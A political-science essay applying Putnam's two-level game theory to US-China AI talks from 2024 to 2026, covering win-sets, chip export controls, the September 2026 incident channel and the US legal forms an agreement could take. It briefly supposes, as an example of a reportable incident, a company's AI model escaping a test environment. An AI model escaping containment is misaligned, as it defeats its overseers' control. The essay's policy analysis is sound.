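# Two-level games and the domestic politics of international AI agreements

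## Negotiating abroad and at home: the theory and the AI talks so far

A two-level game is a negotiation in which a government bargains with other governments and with its own domestic actors at the same time. The American political scientist Robert Putnam set out the theory in 1988 to explain why some international agreements come about and others fail. Scholars have since applied it to trade, arms control and other subjects, recently including artificial intelligence. The United States and China have talked about the dangers of AI on and off since 2024. Any agreement between their presidents must also satisfy ministries, armed forces and companies at home and, in the United States, Congress and the voters.

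### The Bonn summit of 1978

Putnam (1988) begins *Diplomacy and domestic politics* with the 1978 economic summit at Bonn. The Western economies were recovering slowly from the first oil shock. President Jimmy Carter's administration wanted Germany and Japan to act as "locomotives", stimulating their own economies so that others would grow too. The Germans and the Japanese answered that prudent managers should not have to bail out spendthrifts. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt also complained about how much oil America imported, while Carter's energy programme was deadlocked in Congress.

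At Bonn the three governments traded commitments. Schmidt agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of Germany's gross national product. Takeo Fukuda, the Japanese prime minister, pledged new efforts to reach 7 percent growth. Carter promised to lift controls on domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. The three governments then kept almost all of these promises, though American oil prices were to reach world levels only in October 1981, safely after the presidential election.

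Each leader had promised something that a powerful minority inside his own government already wanted. In Germany the expansionists were in the Chancellor's Office, the Economics Ministry, the Social Democratic party and the trade unions. The Finance Ministry, the Free Democrats in the governing coalition, the banks and the Bundesbank opposed them. Schmidt pretended to be reluctant to the end, and only his closest advisers suspected that he had "let himself be pushed" into a policy he privately favoured. In Japan the trade ministry, the Economic Planning Agency, business interests and some politicians of the ruling party wanted more stimulus, and they used American pressure as an argument against a stubborn Ministry of Finance. In Washington key economic officials favoured a tougher energy policy, while the president's closest political aides opposed it. American negotiators occasionally even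 invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil imports.

Putnam concludes that the minorities could not have won without foreign pressure, because their opponents outnumbered them in each capital, and that foreign pressure would have failed without allies inside each government. It is less clear how much each cause mattered, and the participants disagreed. An official at the Japanese finance ministry attributed 70 percent of the outcome to foreign pressure and 30 percent to internal politics, while a colleague at the trade ministry guessed half and half. Putnam concedes that the claim about what would have happened without the summit is harder to establish than the rest. Bonn is also a single, successful case, so it shows that a willing minority abroad can make a deal possible but not how often such a minority exists.

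### The terms of the theory

Putnam draws a simple model from this story, in which two negotiators seek an agreement that people in both their countries must accept. Level I is the bargaining between the governments, and Level II is the bargaining inside each country over whether to accept the result. The chief negotiator, usually a head of government or a delegate, takes part in both. Putnam at first assumes that this person has no preferences and only wants a deal that constituents will like, but he later drops the assumption. It does not fit Schmidt, who wanted the stimulus that he pretended to resist.

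The two levels overlap. Governments consult at home before they open talks abroad, test possible terms on their constituents, and then return to the negotiations. Sometimes the expectation of rejection at home is enough to end a negotiation. Putnam's example is the arms-for-hostages exchange that the American and Iranian governments both seem to have favoured in the 1980s. It collapsed once it became public, without any vote at Level II.

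That example depends on Putnam's broad meaning of ratification, which covers any domestic decision needed to adopt or carry out an agreement. Some ratification is formal, such as the requirement that two thirds of the United States Senate consent to a treaty. Informal ratification can be just as decisive. If a debtor government promises austerity to the International Monetary Fund and the trade unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed, regardless of what parliament did. Ratification also does not require democracy. In 1930 Japan's constitution, as its interpreters then read it, gave the military a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty. An analyst has to identify who can block an agreement or withhold the support it needs, and a constitution may list only some of them.

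Putnam's one formal condition is that both sides must ratify the identical agreement, so a domestic body that amends the text has in effect rejected it unless the other parties approve the change. His central concept is the win-set, the set of all Level I agreements that would gain the necessary consent at home. An agreement can last only if it falls within both countries' win-sets. If the win-sets don't overlap, even skilled negotiators can't produce such an agreement. Larger win-sets are more likely to overlap, but a negotiator whose win-set looks large is easier to press for concessions.

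### How the theory differs from its rivals

Putnam thought it often radically misleading to treat the state as a single actor with a single interest, as much writing on diplomacy does ("China wants", "Washington fears"). On nearly every important issue, top officials disagree about what the national interest demands. In 1978, for example, German officials were divided over fiscal policy and American officials over oil. Putnam proposed treating "the state" as a plural noun. Robert Strauss, who negotiated for the United States in the Tokyo Round of trade talks, recalled spending as much time bargaining with American industry, labour and Congress as with foreign governments. Even Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who worked in a tradition that assumes unified states, found top decision-makers divided in half of the international crises they studied.

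Scholars had already compiled long catalogues of the parties, lobbies and agencies that influence foreign policy, but Putnam found these inadequate. A catalogue can include the influence of trade unions in Germany and oil prices in America without explaining how the two interact in one negotiation. They are connected because the same agreement must pass at home on both sides. A shift in opinion within one country changes what its government can accept, and so changes what the other government can get.

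Putnam also warned against modeling domestic politics on only one side of a negotiation. In an earlier model by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, the American president cared about popularity at home, but the Soviet leadership faced no domestic constraints. Analysts applying the theory to Beijing should be slow to assume the same of China's leaders.

Putnam acknowledged that the theory has limits. It began as a metaphor of two game boards, and even many simple two-player games have no determinate solution. The theory will not predict the terms of an AI agreement, but it helps us see what to look for in the record, including who promised what, in what form, and whether the people at home on each side were hearing about the same agreement.

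### American and Chinese understandings on AI, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China have so far reached only political commitments on AI, which are not legally binding and usually need no vote. Neither the US Senate nor China's legislature has had a treaty to consider. Ratification has therefore been informal, and it depends on whether ministries, armed forces and companies act on what their leaders said.

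The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. The two governments seem to have had different aims. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw AI as another way to stabilise the whole relationship, much as climate talks had been, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. They exchanged views but adopted no joint text. In their separate summaries, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. The channel did not continue under the next US administration.

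In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The leaders signed nothing, but both governments included the point in their published summaries of the meeting, and on this occasion the two accounts matched. The commitment covered no other military use of AI and included no verification measures for checking that each side was complying. In mid-2026 Asia Society still counted it as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

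Official dialogue then lapsed for more than two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found this gap remarkable given the speed of the technology and the growing number of incidents. The gap ended, on paper, with President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, told reporters that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports the announcement in two short paragraphs, with no date, agenda or list of participants for the dialogue. The United States had not issued a similar statement when Asia Society published its analysis some weeks later.

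#### The Washington summit, September 2026

The next step grew out of trade talks. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, was leading those talks for Trump and so became the chief negotiator on AI as well, although the Treasury has little history in the field. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two teams discussed AI during their economic consultations just before Xi's state visit to Washington. At the end of the visit, which ran from 23 to 25 September, both governments published lists of outcomes. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese list is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), where AI comes seventh of eight.

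The lists agree on substance. Under both, the two countries would hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two texts and shows that their wording differs. The White House wrote that the countries had "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" whose next exchange would take place "by November 2026". In the Chinese text, the two sides agree "on the establishment of" an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026".

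Most of this is trivial, but the name matters more. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to use it. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Each government could thus describe the same channel to its public in its own terms, which does no harm as long as the channel works.

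Both texts have a larger gap. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel and what a warning would contain. Under the September texts, each government is free to decide whether to report, for example, a company's model escaping a test environment or a state's hackers using a model against a power grid. Such vagueness makes an agreement easier to accept at home, because no agency has yet learned what it would have to disclose.

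The Chinese list also included a separate military item, a promise to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The promise leaves the terms to be agreed later, and it does not mention AI.

#### Did the dialogue meet in November?

Early evidence was limited. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, the financial news site Wallstreetcn reported in *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. The reply may mean that the ministry, which had led the Chinese side in Geneva, was no longer responsible for the dialogue.

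Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said that the coming meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue, and that the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report of the speech, adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he feared losing the American lead. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due, and noted that public statements did not reveal who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. It remains unclear whether the delegations held a separate session before the end of the month.

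#### The Shenzhen understanding, November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had reached an understanding on military AI, and called it one of the major achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two different versions of the understanding from that interview. In one, people should "always be involved" when AI makes a military decision of any kind. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

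The first of these promises would cover a drone choosing a target, while a general might satisfy the second by approving a campaign and letting the drones choose the targets. Either promise goes well beyond the one made in Lima, which concerned only nuclear weapons.

The Chinese account of the meeting contains neither version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xi offers this as a proposal, and the article does not mention military decisions. The only agreement Xinhua reports is on an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

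The understanding Bessent described may be real. Xi's phrase about human control is compatible with it, and leaders often say more in private than their press offices release. But the evidence for a Chinese commitment on military decisions is one American official's oral summary, and neither side had explained by 28 November how the arrangement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

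Putnam's theory requires both sides to ratify the identical agreement. Without a common text, the Chinese military and the Pentagon cannot accept or refuse the same thing. The Bonn pledges were easier to track. Putnam notes that players will tolerate some difference between what a leader says abroad and at home, but that in the end energy prices either rise or they don't. Nothing in the AI understandings is yet as visible as the price of oil. The incident channel comes closest, since an outsider could at least learn whether it exists and who answers it.

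Trump's position in Shenzhen is a reason not to read too much into the understanding. On the day of the meeting, he rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had extended its chip export controls, which restrict foreign buyers' purchases of advanced AI chips and access to them, to cover overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. Bessent insisted that such competition would not affect the military understanding.

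The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of 2026. AsiaOne expects them to discuss tariff cuts on some $30 billion of goods traded in each direction and the future of the tariff truce, which they extended by two months in September. The AI channel came out of those trade talks and is exposed to the same strains. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the new chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington as the most likely tests of the détente.

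## Win-sets: what makes an agreement acceptable at home

The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 required little of anyone at home. A stricter agreement might require both countries to test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, before release. Companies, agencies and legislators would all have reasons to object. Putnam's concept of the win-set describes the range of agreements they might accept. The two countries' win-sets must overlap for an agreement to last, and small ones may not.

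Putnam's grimmest example is the long negotiation between Britain and Argentina over the Falkland Islands. One country or the other rejected several tentative agreements for domestic reasons. Putnam writes that war was virtually inevitable once it became clear that no terms would be acceptable in both. A small win-set can also help a negotiator, who is harder to pressure into concessions when few terms would be accepted at home. But Milner and Rosendorff (1997), in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, find that this advantage holds only under certain conditions.

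### What sets the size of a win-set

Putnam argues that the size of a win-set depends on the preferences and possible coalitions of domestic actors, the institutions through which they decide, and the negotiators' tactics.

People judge an agreement against the no-agreement outcome, which is what they face if the talks fail. In 1986, Congresswoman Lynn Martin said she supported a tax bill that worried her because the alternative was no reform at all, not a perfect bill. People who lose little when talks fail can be more selective about what they accept. For example, a family with two wages will go on strike more readily than a family with one. For the same reason, Putnam expects large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States to have small win-sets, sign fewer agreements and drive harder bargains in those they do sign.

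The win-set also depends on who takes an interest. When the burdens of a deal fall on a few people, those few have special influence over whether it passes. Publicity tends to bring in groups that worry less about failing to reach a deal, which shrinks the win-set. Putnam thinks this happened on both sides of the Panama Canal negotiations, and he gives it as one reason professional diplomats value secrecy.

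The voting rule is the most obvious institutional influence on which agreements are acceptable at home. If a treaty needs two thirds of the US Senate, thirty-four senators can stop it, and fewer texts will pass than under a simple majority. Political practices matter too. Putnam points to the Japanese practice of seeking the broadest possible consensus before acting, which narrows what Japan can accept. He also notes that strong party discipline widens what a government can promise. Legislatures can also change the rule. In 1974 Congress guaranteed future trade agreements a straight yes-or-no vote, because its handling of an earlier agreement had made foreign governments wary. The same act set up private-sector committees, which made interest groups confront the consequences of their own demands.

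Negotiators can enlarge a win-set with side payments, which are benefits, often on another issue, given in exchange for consent. Carter's White House offered public works projects to wavering senators during the fight over the Panama Canal treaties. Side payments may also come from abroad. Putnam judges these mainly by how much they raise the chance of ratification in the receiving country, rather than, as is usual, by their worth to that country as a whole. A trade concession on a product important to a committed free-trader in Congress does not improve that chance, while a smaller one that wins over an undecided member may decide the vote.

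International agreements can also offer things that no domestic bargain could. In 1978, some American opponents of higher oil prices might have accepted them in exchange for more export jobs from faster growth in Germany, but Washington could not deliver that growth without an international agreement. Putnam calls this synergistic linkage. It changes the available options without changing anyone's preferences.

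### Disagreeing about how much, and disagreeing about what

On some issues, which Putnam calls homogeneous, everyone at home wants the same thing and they differ only over how much to concede for it. His examples include the SALT talks on nuclear arms. American hawks and doves both wanted deeper cuts to Soviet missiles but disagreed over how far to risk deadlock to get them. On these issues, every gain abroad helps the negotiator at home, and division at home mostly raises the risk that a deal will fail.

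On heterogeneous issues, constituents want opposite things. Some American critics of the 1919 Treaty of Versailles thought its terms too severe and others thought them too soft, so harsher terms would have gained some votes and lost others. Such division can help a negotiator by making more deals acceptable at home, as Putnam shows with an example of two possible deals, X and Y. Suppose 45 percent of constituents would accept only X, another 45 percent would accept only Y, and the remaining 10 percent prefer Y but would accept either. Each deal then beats no agreement by 55 to 45, so the negotiator can bring home whichever one the other country will sign. If instead 90 percent would accept only X and the same 10 percent would accept either, X passes unanimously and Y gets only 10 percent of the vote, so the negotiator for this more united country can offer only X.

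AI negotiations contain both kinds of issue. How much an American laboratory should reveal about its testing methods is mostly a question of degree. Selling advanced chips to China divides Americans who want more sales from those who want none.

### An invented example

In this invented example, possible agreements range from 0, no limits on AI, to 100, strict limits. State A's leader would accept anything from 10 to 70, but State A's legislature would accept at most 35. State B would accept anything from 45 to 80.

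A treaty that needs the legislature's consent fails, because the legislature accepts nothing above 35 and State B accepts nothing below 45. If the leader can act alone, any deal from 45 to 70 is possible, even though everyone's preferences are the same. But such a deal would be well above what the legislature wants, and the leader would still need the legislature's approval for any money or new laws required to carry it out.

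State A now offers chips as a side payment. State B becomes more willing to compromise, and its floor falls from 45 to 30. But legislators in State A dislike strengthening a rival and become less willing to restrain their own companies, so their ceiling falls from 35 to 20. The treaty fails by the same 10 points as before.

Finally, suppose there are no chips, but an AI accident frightens the legislature. Having no agreement now looks worse, so the ceiling rises to 50, and a treaty between 45 and 50 becomes possible.

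| Situation | Legislature's ceiling in A | B's floor | Treaty | Deal by A's leader alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No side payment | 35 | 45 | None | 45 to 70 |
| A offers chips | 20 | 30 | None | 30 to 70 |
| Accident, no chips | 50 | 45 | 45 to 50 | 45 to 70 |

A treaty is possible only if the legislature's ceiling is at least as high as State B's floor. A side payment therefore brings a treaty closer only if it lowers the foreign floor by more than it lowers the ceiling at home, and to make a treaty possible here, the difference would have to be at least 10 points. The chips lowered both by 15 points, so the gap stayed the same. They did widen the leader's room for a deal, which is one reason a leader and a legislature may judge the same offer differently. The table assumes that the accident leaves State B's position unchanged. If the accident raised State B's floor above 50, the treaty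 would fail again.

### Chips for safety

The example is based on a real proposal that the United States ease its chip export controls if China commits to stronger AI safety measures. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that Washington should reject any such deal in 2026, as it did in 2024. He says little directly about why, but his account of the Geneva talks gives a reason. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Since then, he argues, China has begun to take those risks seriously for its own reasons. The Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, called the results similar to Anthropic's. If Beijing has its own interest in preventing a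 catastrophe, Washington has less need to offer concessions for its cooperation.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) objects to the quality of the safety work the United States would get. He argues that making advanced AI safe is a complex, changing problem and that progress on it takes a genuine and sustained desire to solve it, so a government that did the work as a half-hearted concession would do it badly. If looser controls are all that Chinese officials want from the dialogue, he would walk away. This is the stronger of the two arguments because it would hold even if both presidents wanted the trade. The United States would still have difficulty measuring China's effort, which is harder to count than chips.

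Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel" instead of a bargain. Each country would reduce the risks because its own security requires it, whatever the other does, and the two would exchange warnings and testing methods. Binding agreements would be welcome but not necessary. In Putnam's terms, this largely avoids the need for overlapping win-sets, since neither side has to ratify a common text. However, neither side would have any obligation to the other, and Sheehan concedes that the approach might prove insufficient.

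The best case for loosening chip controls in exchange for a non-proliferation agreement comes from the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who initially supported the controls. In an interview with The Wire China in May 2026, he argued that they had slowed China only a little, leaving it about six months behind. He also warned that Chinese laboratories were releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download, and that criminals or terrorists would eventually use a powerful one for cyberattacks or to make a biological weapon. Both governments have reason to prevent that, much as Washington and Moscow had reason to stop the spread of nuclear weapons despite distrusting each other. Mallaby would not give up the controls unilaterally, but he would consider loosening them as a "sweetener" to secure an agreement. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) shares his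 premise that the controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI, though its title suggests less optimism about trading them away.

Mallaby acknowledges that his evidence came from an eight-day book tour and some thirty conversations. His translator warned him that the Communist Party had little willingness to do anything but accelerate. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden administration, also disputes the forecast. He told Mallaby that as AI came to need more computing power, the chip shortage would hurt China more and the American lead would grow. The two disagree largely about what would happen without an agreement. If McGuire is right, the United States can wait and should demand large concessions in return for its chips. If Mallaby is right, it would be trading something of modest and perhaps declining value to avert a growing danger.

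Recent experience suggests that offering China chips might not gain much in return. In August 2025 Trump let Nvidia and AMD, two American chip designers, sell certain AI chips to China for a 15 percent share of the revenue, which Fortune (2025) said turned the controls into something like a bargaining chip. In December he offered more powerful chips for 25 percent. *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (FDD, 2025) reported that Chinese authorities planned to limit purchases and exclude the chips from subsidy programmes. In September 2026 the licensed chips were still not selling, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes this to Beijing's view that dependence on American chips is a weakness Washington could exploit at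 any time, and says Beijing would rather use inferior Chinese chips for a while. Chinese companies evidently feel differently, since they rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. But Putnam's rule is to ask whose consent an offer would gain, and the companies that want the chips may not be the people who must approve a safety commitment.

Offering China looser chip controls is politically difficult for the American side. After the August 2025 deal, Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) predicted that the China hawks in the administration would be deeply displeased, and opposition has hardened since. When Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November 2026 in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, MacCarthy saw both parties in Congress unite behind tighter chip controls.

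The proposal also splits its potential supporters. Domino Theory reported in May 2026 that Anthropic wanted tighter controls on safety grounds. The company argued that if Chinese models caught up, firms in both countries would rush out products with less testing. So one prominent advocate of AI safety opposes trading chips for an agreement, while those who want to sell chips don't particularly need a safety agreement. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the same article, responded that a strategy of denial would make technical talks with China harder. His argument supports restraint in adding new controls more strongly than it supports trading away existing ones.

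MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, concluded that the talks should exclude export controls. The dialogue agreed in September required little, and in mid-November, with Congress moving towards tighter chip controls, MacCarthy judged that it still seemed to be on track. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, had judged a week before the summit that neither country was ready to slow down. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, doubt that talk would be enough to secure an agreement that did slow development. They argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to obtain a mutual one. Such a threat would make having no agreement worse for China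 without changing what it is offered.

### Separate preferences and unequal information

Putnam's basic model gives each country a single body of constituents who vote a deal up or down. Helen Milner corrects this by giving the executive, the legislature and the interest groups separate preferences and different information. The invented example already separates the leader from the legislature, but it assumes that everyone can see where on the scale an agreement falls, which legislators often can't. Putnam also wrote about uncertainty, but chiefly about how little negotiators know of the other country's politics.

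Milner and Rosendorff (1996), in *Trade Negotiations, Information and Domestic Politics*, built a model of international bargaining that includes a domestic ratification game with incomplete information at home. In the model, cooperation becomes more likely when lobbies inform Congress about the treaty, especially where cooperation would otherwise fail, and less likely as government grows more divided. These are deductions from a model of trade agreements and would need testing before anyone relied on them for AI.

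The same reasoning applies to the scale. After the accident, State A's legislature will accept anything up to 50. The leader brings home a treaty that stands at 48, but legislators can't tell this from its technical annexes, and they know the leader would have signed at 65. They may well vote it down. Suppose an industry group then studies the text and endorses it. If legislators know that this group dislikes limits even more than they do, they can infer that the treaty is under their ceiling, and it passes. The endorsement matters more when the leader's and the legislature's positions are further apart.

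Developers are the best-informed groups on AI, so Singer wants the US government to work closely with them while staying alert to their interests. How informative an endorsement is depends on the endorser's interests. A legislator would learn almost nothing about the safety half of a chips-for-safety treaty from a chip maker's praise, because the company would gain from the sales whatever the limits were.

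### Measuring a win-set before the vote

A sceptic may say that win-sets explain nothing, because the analyst decides whether they overlapped only after seeing whether the deal passed. Putnam himself complained that theories of "state strength" risked tautology, and a critic could make the same complaint about his theory.

Casual uses of the term "win-set" can fairly be criticized for inferring the win-set from the outcome. Putnam insists that any testable version of the theory must rest on an account of who holds power at home and what they want. Such evidence can contradict what the outcome suggests. Putnam cites estimates that perhaps 80 percent of the American public and the Senate in 1919 would have ratified the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations, which Britain and France would have accepted. The treaty failed because President Woodrow Wilson refused the reservations, so inferring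 the win-set from that failure would be a mistake.

To measure a win-set in advance, an analyst would first identify whose consent an agreement needs and under what rule. The analyst would then choose specific texts, such as a duty to report escaped models within three days rather than "AI safety" in general, and estimate whether each of those people would prefer each text to no agreement. Evidence includes past votes on similar provisions, private head counts by party managers, and surveys that ask people to choose between concrete terms and no agreement. Finally, the analyst would publish the range of terms expected to pass. If a text well outside that range passed, the estimate would have been wrong, and the analyst could not redraw the range afterwards to fit the result.

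For deals covering two issues, Putnam suggests drawing curves through all the packages that would lose the same number of votes. Counting likely votes for several combinations of chip sales and testing rules would give points on such a curve. The curve for the smallest majority that could ratify a deal marks the edge of the win-set. He also mentions a cruder method, in which a negotiator submits a trial agreement for ratification to prove that it will fail.

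What negotiators say about their own limits is poor evidence, because they gain by understating what they could accept, but it can still be useful. Before the Bonn summit, Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to Germany and then told Schmidt at length about his own political difficulties, to persuade Schmidt that immediate decontrol of oil prices was impossible but decontrol by 1981 was feasible. This prediction about a win-set proved correct. Most such assessments are less accurate. Putnam found that the negotiators at Bonn usually misjudged politics in the other capitals, and Snyder and Diesing concluded that governments in crises "did pretty miserably" at such judgments.

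A government's behaviour is better evidence of what it would accept than its statements are. Beijing has shown little enthusiasm for the chips that Washington licensed, which implies that offering more of them would hardly lower the minimum it would accept in an agreement. This estimate would be wrong if Chinese officials gave a verifiable safety commitment in exchange for those chips. The evidence is weaker for the more advanced designs that the United States still withheld in May 2026. Beijing might value those more highly, but Congress would also be more reluctant to release them.

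## The United States: who must consent to an AI agreement

Congress is reluctant to let China buy advanced chips, but this restrains a president only where Congress has a say, and whether it does depends partly on an agreement's legal form. The president can make the same promise to China in four legal forms, and different people can block each one.

### Four legal forms

| Form | Who can block it | New duties for private AI developers | What Congress must receive |
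|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president, or more than a third of the senators voting | Possible, but usually only with a further law from both houses | The text, for the Senate's consent |
| Agreement approved by both houses | The president, a majority in either house, or 41 senators who filibuster | Possible, through the approving law | The text, for a vote in both houses |
| Agreement on the president's own authority | The president; Congress only by passing a law against it or refusing money | Only what existing law already allows | The text and its legal basis, in a monthly report |
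| Political commitment | The president, and any agency or company whose cooperation it needs | None | The text and its legal basis, but only if the commitment "qualifies" |

A treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate if all 100 senators vote. It may also need the support of the House of Representatives. If a treaty called for fines on AI companies that hid accidents, Congress would normally have to create those fines by law, and the House could refuse.

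Presidents have made most large trade deals as congressional-executive agreements, which both houses approve by passing an ordinary law. A simple majority in each house is formally enough, but ending a filibuster in the Senate takes 60 votes. Congress can remove that obstacle by promising a yes-or-no vote in advance, as it did for trade in 1974. The approving law can also impose duties on companies directly, so this would probably be the most practical route for an agreement that required developers to test models or report incidents.

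The third form needs no vote. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department recognises three sources of authority for such agreements: an earlier treaty, a statute, and the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution. The Supreme Court has accepted that Article II alone lets a president settle some foreign claims, but courts have said little about how much further the power goes.

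A president acting alone cannot create a new legal duty for a private company, but can use the considerable powers that Congress has already granted. Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, describes a Commerce Department export-control directive of 12 June 2026 that forced Anthropic to take two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide. A president who had promised Beijing to restrain a dangerous model would therefore have some power to do so. The government has less power over testing before release. An executive order of 2 June lets it review powerful models for up to 30 days before launch, but companies take part voluntarily. Five Democratic senators later asked the administration what legal authority it had for its export orders, and a company could raise the same question in court.

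Every understanding on AI between the United States and China so far has been a political commitment, the fourth form. Congress doesn't vote on such commitments, but since 2023 it has had a right to see some of them.

#### What Congress must be told

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the State Department to send Congress the international agreements that a president makes without the Senate's consent. In 2022 Congress extended the act to "qualifying non-binding instruments". The Secretary of State must now send both kinds every month to the party leaders in each house and to the two foreign affairs committees, and explain the legal authority for each one. The department must publish most of them within about 120 days.

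A non-binding text qualifies if officials could reasonably expect it to have a significant effect on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either committee asks about it in writing. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee used this rule to request the government's arrangements with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States. The Secretary of State then submitted the diplomatic notes.

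The act has two gaps that matter for AI. First, it exempts non-binding instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. Second, it requires officials to put oral agreements in writing, but the Congressional Research Service finds no such explicit rule for non-binding oral commitments. The understanding on military AI that Bessent described after Shenzhen could fall into both gaps, since he reported it orally and the Pentagon would have to carry it out. The exemption does not cover every military text, however. The State Department has used the act's reporting process for a multilateral political understanding on the responsible military use of AI.

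The incident channel agreed in September 2026 is a stronger candidate for reporting. Under State Department rules, officials are supposed to consider a text's importance to relations with another country and Congress's interest in it. But the two governments issued separate lists with different wording, so the administration could argue that there is no instrument to report. If it accepts that there is one, it would have to publish the text by about late January 2027. In either case, members of Congress would gain information and perhaps an embarrassing hearing, but they would not be able to veto the agreement.

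### Announcing limits in advance: the Byrd-Hagel resolution

Legislators can declare what they would reject before a text exists. In July 1997, five months before governments met in Kyoto to agree on limits on greenhouse gases, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican. The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) opposed signing any agreement that limited the emissions of developed countries unless developing countries also took on specific, scheduled commitments in the same period. It also opposed signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution called for any text sent to the Senate for consent to come with a detailed account of its costs and of the laws needed to carry it out.

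The first condition was already nearly impossible to meet, because in 1995 the negotiating governments had adopted a mandate that exempted developing countries from new commitments. Later in 1997 the chief American negotiator, Tim Wirth, told a group of senators that these countries were very unlikely to be part of the Kyoto deal, and one senator warned, in a speech printed in the Congressional Record, that leaving them out would surely defeat the treaty. Senators and negotiators were in direct contact. Byrd (1998), in *Global Climate Change*, recalled that senators and staff from a monitoring group recommended by the resolution went to Kyoto as part of the American delegation.

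President Bill Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. The protocol met neither condition, according to *Kyoto Anniversary* by CEI, an advocacy group that opposed it.

The resolution was an excellent measure of the Senate's win-set before the bargain was struck, but it did little to produce a deal that the Senate could accept. Other governments kept to their mandate, and the president signed anyway, because a "sense of the Senate" resolution has no legal force. Senators also risk little by voting for such a resolution, so the count of 95 probably exaggerates how many would have opposed a compromise treaty.

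An AI agreement with China would easily satisfy Byrd and Hagel's first condition, since China would take on commitments from the start, but senators doubt that China would keep them. The positions they have announced in advance mostly concern chips. In late 2025 Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced a resolution to keep the chips needed for frontier AI out of China, as Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* reported. Days earlier Trump, who had previously considered such sales, had said that China could not have Nvidia's best chips. In 2026 members of Congress tried to write the limit into law.

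### The chip bills

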